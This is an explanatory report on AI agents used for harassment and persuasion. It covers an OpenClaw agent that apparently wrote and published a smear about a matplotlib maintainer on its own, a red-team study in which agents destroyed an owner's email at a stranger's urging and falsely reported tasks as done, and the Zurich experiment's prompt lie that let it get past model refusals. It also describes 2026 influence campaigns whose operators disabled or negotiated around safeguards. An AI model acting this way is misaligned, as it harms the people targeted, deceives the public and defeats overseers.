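The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not reach the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent dealt with. Switching models made things worse for those people, because no developer was in a position to notice a pattern and it was harder to tell whose model had written the attack.

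The operator told the agent to set up scheduled tasks for almost everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects, writing fixes, opening pull requests and answering comments. The blog was there so the operator could read about this work without getting messages. The operator's messages were five or ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

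That reply is probably the most damaging detail in the account. The agent was bringing comments to its operator, who could have stepped in but instead told it to stop bringing them. The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported that its post had been badly received, the operator answered "you should act more professional." The operator kept it running for six days after the attack.

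### Whether somebody ordered it

Most of this rests on the word of somebody whom nobody can identify. Shambaugh considers three explanations and puts a probability on each.

He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review. The research and long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand, and they contained factual errors typical of language models. The writing reads like AI text, while the operator's own post wanders and has spelling mistakes. A troll would probably have attacked other people too, and would have had little reason to apologise. The attack also stayed up after the apology, so it seems nobody was looking after the blog.

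Within that 75%, Shambaugh leaves open how the persona file became so combative. The operator may have written it that way, since "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" look like human mistakes. Or the agent may have edited the file bit by bit, since other lines read like AI writing and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared. The agent also spent time early on at Moltbook, a forum for agents, and may have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote a few of the lines and the agent added others.

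Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator could message the agent at any point in the 59 hours. The published persona file could be fake, and the only activity logs are GitHub's. OpenClaw was attracting much excitement, so someone might have sought attention by pretending that their agent was acting alone. Profit was another possible motive, because a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun appeared within two hours of the story taking off, though he suspects that unconnected opportunists created it.

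The remaining 5% is the probability that a person posing as an AI wrote the article or had a chatbot draft it. This possibility gets some weight because nothing like the attack had happened before and humans often pose as agents on Moltbook.

The 59-hour record is good evidence against a lone human impostor, who would have needed to sleep. It is much weaker evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack, because one private message would leave no trace on GitHub. The agent's account does not help much either. It later commented that the operator's guidance about not arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, but in the same comment it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself. The main remaining evidence that the attack was not ordered is the operator's account and the lack of an obvious motive. The messages between operator and agent would settle the question, and old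 versions of SOUL.md, which Shambaugh asked for, would show who made the file combative.

Reporters drew different conclusions from the same material. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media warned in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that nobody could know from the public information whether an agent had acted alone. In *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes*, Techdirt stated as fact that a coder "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign", an explanation to which Shambaugh gives a one-in-five chance.

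### The same harm, but different blame

Shambaugh thinks people worry too much about whether somebody ordered the attack. If somebody did, targeted harassment now takes little effort and is very hard to trace. If nobody did, software already in use attacks people who obstruct it. He adds that if an agent can drift into this behaviour by accident, somebody could easily cause it on purpose.

He is right about the harm to the person attacked. The article makes the same claims about him in every version, and a search for his name finds it either way. The attack did him fairly little harm, partly because he was unusually well prepared. He already knew what OpenClaw was, so he did not take the article for the work of an obsessive who might turn up at his house. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply. Even so, he estimates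 that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its blog. That is only an impression from the threads he happened to read, but it suggests that the article could persuade people who saw nothing else. He also wonders what would happen if an employer asked a chatbot to assess his job application and the chatbot found the article.

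Blame depends on what happened. An operator who ordered the article deliberately used the agent to damage a man's reputation. An operator who wrote a belligerent persona file and then stopped paying attention was careless, and the file made a public quarrel fairly likely. If the agent wrote the worst lines of the file itself, the operator is less to blame for the wording, but still chose to let an agent rewrite its own instructions and publish without review. In that case the makers of OpenClaw also deserve more of the blame, since they invite the agent to edit its instructions in the standard file. If a person only posed as an agent, OpenClaw was not involved.

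The right remedy also depends on whether the operator wanted the attack. Requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything about a named individual would probably have stopped an attack that nobody ordered, but an operator who wanted the attack would simply approve it. Shambaugh proposes making agents identifiable, making their owners traceable and liable, and requiring platforms to enforce this. These measures are aimed at both cases, but their main advantage over an approval step is against malicious operators, so the choice between the two policies depends partly on which case is more common.

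The operator bears some of the blame whether or not they ordered the attack, because they could have taken the article down once the agent reported the bad reaction, and did not. They could also have taken away the agent's access to the blog, required approval for each post or switched it off. The agent was therefore wrong to claim in a later comment that an operator can only add a note to an agent's prompt, unlike a boss, who can dismiss an employee. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive around the time of his fourth post. The later section on the law discusses whether a court would hold an operator liable for an attack that nobody ordered.

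### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. In one, which 404 Media reproduces, he supposedly warned that the line between human intent and machine output would "grow harder to trace". The quote sounds like him, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

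Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, reports how Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, explained the mistake. He said he was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI systems, which may be why the first tool failed. Shambaugh had guessed that a chatbot could not open the page and made up something plausible instead.

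Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day. On the Sunday, its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a signed note admitting that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and that this broke the site's rules. He also apologised to Shambaugh. Edwards publicly took full responsibility and said his co-author had played no part in the error. He had lost his job by the end of the month.

In both cases, a language model produced false text about Shambaugh, and the person using it let the text go out without checking it. This happened at Ars Technica despite a written policy against it. But the article carried its authors' names, and they had an editor and an employer. More than 1,300 readers commented on the editor's note, and they knew whom to blame. Shambaugh describes the episode as an example of accountability working. The signed correction took two days, whereas the agent's operator took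 most of a week to appear and never gave a name.

The example is slightly uncomfortable, though, because the heaviest consequence fell on a reporter who was ill at the time. The public explanations also barely cover why nobody else at the site checked the quotations against the blog before publication.

### Six agents in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, a study run in the same month and with the same software, is the nearest thing to a controlled version of the Rathbun case. It tested six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and they had email accounts and access to a private Discord server, where their owners and other people could talk to them. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, for instance by impersonating people or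 planting instructions in material the agents would read.

The paper's abstract mentions eleven representative cases, while the timeline in the online edition has sixteen, four of them under the heading "Defensive". In one kind of failure, similar to the attack on Shambaugh, agents passed libellous claims to one another. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

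In the first case, Natalie Shapira, one of the researchers but not the owner of an agent called Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash then announced that the reset was complete. It had lost access to its mail, but it had not properly checked that the secret was gone. Ash had destroyed something that belonged to its owner because a stranger was persistent, and it had quite possibly failed to delete the secret.

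Ash and Rathbun both took a drastic step over a minor matter, and neither needed its owner's approval. A person pushed Ash towards that step, while Rathbun, if its operator is telling the truth, took it without being pushed.

The study gives some reason for doubt on this point. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents acted on their own, and people started most of the actions. The agents seldom scheduled tasks unless an owner told them to, and they kept asking for detailed instructions, even after one of them had been told to work autonomously. Even a simple instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took days to get right, because the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered. An agent that researched a stranger and published an essay about him without being prompted would have been unusual among them.

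But Rathbun's operator had removed many of the obstacles by ordering scheduled tasks for almost everything and telling the agent not to ask. Language models are also particularly good at writing code and using GitHub. The study therefore seems to justify shifting a little of Shambaugh's 75% to the possibility that the operator ordered the attack, but not reversing his ranking.

The study does not show how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example to show that a failure was possible. They also gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines and let strangers talk to them, against OpenClaw's own security advice. They acknowledge both points and add that the software was at an early stage. Rathbun's operator was also free to ignore that advice, so the set-up may be more realistic than it sounds.

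### After February

TomWikiAssist's reaction to its block is the closest later parallel in the cases covered so far. Nobody seems to keep a good count of such incidents. On 14 November 2026, Matias, a Cornell researcher who studies online communities, asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents being used to harass or intimidate people (Matias, 2026). He expected both deliberate and accidental harassment to become more common. As an example, he linked to Shambaugh's case, which was then nine months old.

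Some software projects have written rules for agents. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a library that Rathbun's code used, bars agents from submitting pull requests on their own and requires a person to check the code first. It also asks contributors not to let an AI speak for them in discussions, except to translate or correct grammar. Rules like these let a maintainer close a request without arguing about the code's quality. They would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, because matplotlib already had a similar rule and the agent published the article on its own blog, where matplotlib's rules did not apply.

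## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

A rule against agents, like NumPy's, helps only if the people enforcing it can tell who is an agent. The volunteer moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, do not allow undisclosed AI content or bots. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich broke that rule to test whether AI could change people's minds there. The moderators found out only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards.

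### How the experiment worked

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster gives its author a "delta" (Δ, the symbol for change). These deltas form a public record of who persuaded whom. Other researchers had studied the forum for years before this experiment.

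The Zurich team described its method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous draft written while the experiment was still running. A language model first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, and models wrote 16 replies to it. Another model chose one reply through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes.

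In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

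| | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human direct replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

In all, 34 accounts posted 1,783 comments, about 15 a day, and received 137 deltas. A person could read that many comments, so these accounts were supervised much more closely than MJ Rathbun, and a researcher had approved every false statement they made about themselves.

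### Invented survivors, counsellors and patients

The moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of the identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The supposed rape victim wrote that he had been 15 and the woman 22, and that she had targeted other boys. Another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother in order to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

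Such claims were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% contained a first-person claim to some identity. Most of these were probably much milder than the rape story, because the category also covers remarks about a job or an ordinary experience. Even the mild claims were false, since a language model has no job or childhood. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum contained no claim to authority. The size of the difference is uncertain, because a language model coded the comments and the human figures come from other threads.

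The researchers also gave false information to the model that profiled the posters. They wrote in its prompt, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces, that the users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. The researchers most likely included the sentence because the model might otherwise have refused.

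The human check seems to have served little purpose if it let all this through. The researchers later said that none of the comments had advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

### How much the delta rates show

The researchers concluded that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum. The random assignment does not directly support that comparison, because it only determined which AI condition a post received. The human figure comes from whoever chose to reply, including people who wrote only a sentence or two. The typical AI comment in the archive was 226 words long and was chosen over 15 other drafts.

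The researchers anticipated this objection and also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies did better than 99% of these users and 98% of the experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The results held when the team allowed for how quickly each comment had appeared. This is better evidence than the comparison with the average reply, and suggests the system was at least as good at earning deltas as a skilled regular.

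A more serious problem is that the researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. If posters who dislike the replies they get are more likely to delete their posts, this would remove failures from the data and raise the success rate. The researchers do not say whether they applied the same exclusion to the human comments.

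As a rough check, the 137 deltas amount to 7.7% of all 1,783 comments, about half the average rate across the draft's three conditions. That is still nearly three times the human rate, but these two figures are not strictly comparable either. The totals may also cover a longer period than the draft, since the archive spans 1,515 threads. The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average reply, but "six times" is not a reliable estimate.

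A delta is also an imprecise measure of changed belief. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of older discussions on the forum, points out that only the poster awards it and that it is all or nothing, so it misses small shifts. It can also overstate a change. In the example discussion in the Zurich draft, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of some subjects awards a delta and thanks the commenter for raising factors he had ignored, which falls short of abandoning the proposal. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought. Deltas also don't measure the effect on people who read an exchange without posting, who may well outnumber the posters.

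Jaidka and Ahmed report that members of the forum asked how the researchers could know that the people they were persuading were human. If AI-run accounts were handing out deltas, the measure would be meaningless. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that human commenters may also have used chatbots to write their arguments. If AI text is more persuasive, that would have raised the human figure and made the gap look smaller than it was. Nobody can now correct for either possibility. *I understand your perspective* (2026), another study of arguments on the forum, avoids the problem by using only comments from before 2016.

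The comparison between the AI conditions is on firmer ground because chance decided which posts went where. Personalised replies beat generic ones by 1.2 percentage points. If the 478 posts split evenly, each rate $p$ rests on about $n=159$ posts, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}\approx 0.043.$$

The data are therefore consistent with any effect of personalisation from a loss of 7 points to a gain of nearly 10. Searching through strangers' histories produced no measurable benefit, though a larger experiment might have found a small one. The archive does not record which condition each comment belonged to, so outsiders cannot work out whether the invented identities helped.

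### What the moderators could have noticed

The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and took this as a sign that AI accounts could blend into a community. But Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a summary of 404 Media's reporting. A shadowban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published the account names.

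The users' silence is also weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, because people who suspected something earlier may have kept quiet to avoid breaking the forum's Rule 3. In their announcement, the moderators reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not break that rule.

There are good reasons for such rules. Gilbert writes that her AskHistorians team removes all public accusations of AI use. Accused members are rarely bots, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years. Some people stop posting after a false accusation. The team itself has wrongly banned real people as bots. It allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal, but each case takes time that volunteers used to spend judging the quality of answers.

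The speed of AI accounts makes moderation harder. Gilbert explains that Reddit's voting favours whatever is posted early, while a good answer takes a person time to write. The Zurich accounts could post a detailed argument within about 15 minutes. Their invented histories were also awkward for moderators to question, because a moderator who asks supposed rape survivors for proof will eventually ask a real one.

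### The complaint and the university's reply

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The moderators say the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

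The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, apologised for breaking the rule on AI comments and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university. They asked it to advise against publication, review how the study had gained approval, apologise publicly, oversee such projects more strictly and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on a community.

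The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the committee promised stricter reviews that would involve the communities concerned. But the committee told the moderators that the project had produced important insights and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. It thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate and said it had no legal power to do so.

The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later sent an apology, quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, saying they had acted in good faith and regretted the discomfort. They also permanently stopped using the data.

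The researchers withdrew the paper under pressure, not because it failed peer review. The draft with its striking percentages is still in circulation, but the full analysis that might have confirmed or corrected them will probably never appear. The moderators argued against publication because it would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar experiments, an objection that would also apply to a well-designed study.

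### Whether the test had to be secret

The researchers' main defence was that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people running a real manipulation campaign would not announce themselves. They also pointed out that posters on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own views.

Telling people that an account is an AI changes how they react. In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), an agent commented on YouTube videos from an account that described itself as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The research bots in *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) identified themselves on their Reddit profiles but not in each comment. This was more honest than not disclosing it at all, but some people may not have noticed, so it is unclear who knew they were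 talking to a bot.

However, the defence covers only part of what the researchers did. A realistic test might require hiding that a comment came from an AI, but it does not require the AI to claim it was raped, and the team could have told its models not to invent a biography. If the researchers wanted to learn whether invented biographies persuade people, the experiment was badly designed for that, because no condition isolated them. Posters who ask for counter-arguments also haven't agreed to let a model compile profiles of them.

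As an example of an acceptable method, the moderators cited a study in which OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. This harms no one on the forum, but it cannot show whether a live poster would change their mind. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which inserts researchers' posts and comments into the Reddit page a participant sees and keeps the participant's votes and replies from reaching the real community. Participants still believe their votes and replies reach the community, so some deception remains, but bystanders are not involved.

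People can consent to a study even when it shows them false material. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, did not hide that their conversation partner was an AI, and corrected the false claims before participants who had seen them left. On r/changemyview, the moderators left the remaining comments up for a while so that members could at least reread them in context.

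The university seems to have considered only harm to individuals when it judged the risks minimal. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Gilbert asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds harm to the groups the accounts impersonated and possible harm to other researchers, since companies have used past scandals as a reason to restrict access to their data. A review of individual risk would miss these harms, though nobody has measured how much trust the forum lost.

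The response harmed the researchers too. One of them reported receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic. The moderators knew the lead researcher's name and kept it private at the researchers' request.

### What controlled experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults, who had all consented, each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

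The Zurich comments were closer to another condition in these experiments, in which people read a single 200-word message written by an AI. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its message, so the message alone had an effect of about 7 points. That makes it plausible that one well-written comment could earn deltas. Points and deltas aren't directly comparable, though. A 7-point shift could mean that many people moved a little, and few of them might have awarded a delta.

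Hackenburg and colleagues also identified what made the models more persuasive, which the Zurich experiment mostly could not do. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found no gain from personalisation, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both papers. The tiny advantage of the personalised comments on Reddit is consistent with these findings.

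Training a model to imitate conversations that had worked did not help significantly either. This may be relevant to the poor results of the community-aligned model, which was trained on winning comments. A more successful technique was to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and then send the best of at least 12. This raised the effect of the open models by 2.3 points and let a small model that can run on a laptop match or beat a much larger commercial one. The Zurich team's tournament of 16 drafts was similar, but its judge had not been trained on measured changes of opinion.

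Facts were more persuasive than psychological techniques. Of eight strategies, telling the model to fill its case with information worked best. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

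That persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

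The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps the Zurich accounts would also have been as persuasive without their invented lives. But the experiment tested false facts from a chatbot, and a personal story from someone who seems to be a real survivor may work differently.

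Opinions about candidates appear harder to move than opinions about issues. Lin and colleagues had over 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The models again mainly used facts and evidence, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied.

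### Persuasion when nobody has asked for an argument

In all of these experiments, the participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that has to fit into people's ordinary use of a chatbot. They built their own assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

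This moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that most people hardly encountered the argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic subjects. But scarcity does not explain everything. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received one because of the instructions was about

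$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still far below 0.36. A passing mention is apparently much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants who used the persuasive version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The study undermines the claim that only an experiment without consent could test hidden persuasion. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but they didn't know what the assistant would argue. Knowing they were in a study may have made them more wary than the posters on Reddit, so the two designs are not equivalent. Velez and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

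The small effect also suggests that r/changemyview was an unusually easy place to persuade people, because its posters ask strangers to change their minds. Most forum posters do not ask for this, so a comment elsewhere may work more like the assistant's passing mentions. But a chatbot has to wait for its user to raise a subject, while someone running forum accounts can search for people already discussing it and post in thousands of threads. An influence operation could therefore reach people much more easily than Velez's assistant did, even if each comment had little effect.

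## The influence campaigns run by AI agents in 2026

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that governments and companies had begun using AI agents to run influence campaigns (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). US officials and security researchers had traced the campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and to two private companies in Israel. The operators built their agents on Chinese open-weight models. The officials said this was one of the first times AI agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating posts.

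The officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders can check few of the details. People who knew the campaigns called them crude, but the operators achieved new speed and scale with very little human work.

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced action against 968 accounts that a Russian bot farm ran on X. Many of the accounts posed as Americans. AI software had generated the profiles, but people operated the software, and it worked only on X. In 2026, by contrast, hundreds of agents opened and ran accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

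### How the campaigns worked

These agents run in the same loop as the retired chef on the cooking forum, but many of them work together toward a common goal. They opened accounts, filled them with posts about politics and current events, joined conversations with real people and coordinated their messages. People still chose the aim and the audience. Frenkel and colleagues report that in most cases the operators had also turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from opening fake accounts or manipulating a discussion.

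Open-weight models made these campaigns easier to run. When somebody runs an influence operation through ChatGPT, OpenAI can examine the prompts and close the account. But an operator can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, and no company can then shut it down, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times article.

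The Iranian campaign especially worried the officials and researchers. Its accounts, active in the first half of 2026, posed as ordinary people in big American cities. They shared popular memes, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers. That is a sizeable following for a crude campaign, but follower counts are a poor measure of readership because some followers may be fake and many of the real ones will have missed most of the posts.

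### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. A US security official said IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on the same four platforms. The accounts replied to people discussing Israel's national elections, which were then about a month away, and posted material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

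IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the New York Times the company was doing "defensive research and testing" with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. He said the company wanted to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse. By his account, IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement with posts and were not very successful.

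Sellek and the official disagree about where the accounts came from. If IntelEye bought them, somebody had already opened them, so it would be an overstatement to say that agents handled "every stage" of the campaign with the most public detail. Since nine in ten accounts did not work, getting usable accounts may have been a bigger obstacle than writing the comments.

Sellek's claim that this was research is hard to judge. Posting on both sides of the Netanyahu question fits a test better than work for a client, who would normally want one side to win. But it also fits an attempt to stir up arguments, or a demonstration for future customers. A test plan written in advance would support his explanation, as would evidence that IntelEye warned the platforms before they found the accounts. Even if he is right, Israelis discussing a real election were presumably talking to agents without knowing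 it. The Zurich researchers did much the same on r/changemyview, though they had at least gone to an ethics committee and told the moderators afterwards.

### What Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI found

Between August and October 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI published reports on influence operations they had stopped. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can count an operation's accounts and their followers. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what operators ask their models to write, sometimes before any of it appears online, but they can't see what happens to the text after it leaves their systems.

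Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mainly covers the first half of the year. Every covert network in it used generative AI, though some used it for little more than profile photos. At the other extreme, a commercial operation based in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI service that wrote relevant comments in bulk to make the network's main accounts look popular. Russian operators trying to influence Armenia's June 2026 election used AI to invent people and make videos of them that matched their profile photos. They also set up their own media brands and promoted genuine news articles that suited them. About 9,600 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages and about 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts.

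The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta's view that AI is now part of systems that can produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". Meta's sentence continues "per unit of output", which weakens the claim, because a large team can put very little work into each post if it publishes enough of them. Meta also writes in the report that it has not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale, and that human and organisational bottlenecks still limit full automation. This is compatible with the Times article if the campaigns were early experiments, but Meta's account of the same months is much less alarming.

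Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. One of the most automated operations produced fake news in Bangladesh. Its operator wrote a program that prompted Claude to write fixed batches of invented headlines and stories in Bengali, and another that queued the finished videos on YouTube. Claude produced at least 300 false stories this way, and the operator wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator also rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection.

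Another operation came closer to using a persistent agent. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Several people shared an agent that kept its instructions in long-term memory, so it could continue without someone directing each session. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. But a committee still approved material, and managers reviewed it.

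Claude refused some requests. It would not help a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. In an operation aimed at Malaysia, the operator responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building the same system. The safeguards prevented some of the worst uses and slowed others, but operators can avoid them by running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

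OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented person named Mia Clark. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, as Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The centre's local employees did much of the published research themselves, without knowing that they worked for Russians.

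Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, writes that the internal reports provided new information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. However, operators have reason to exaggerate when writing to their bosses, so the successes described in the reports need checking against what news outlets published.

"Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation, invented seven Western journalists, placed nearly 100 articles under their names, and posted comments in bulk. It became more active after the US-Iran war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its reach depended on persuading editors to accept the articles, an old method now used with AI-generated text.

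### Reach and automation

Anthropic and OpenAI measure the reach of influence campaigns with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Three, it appears on several platforms and starts to reach real audiences. In Category Four, it gets into the mainstream media, and in Category Five, prominent people amplify it. Category Six requires a real-world consequence, such as a policy change or a call to violence.

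The table compares seven of the operations, including an earlier Russian one from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | Reported by | What AI did | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Anthropic | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | Chose the topics, messages and hashtags | Category One |
| About 70 invented local news sites | Anthropic | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones with a political slant | Built the sites and chose the audiences | Category Two |
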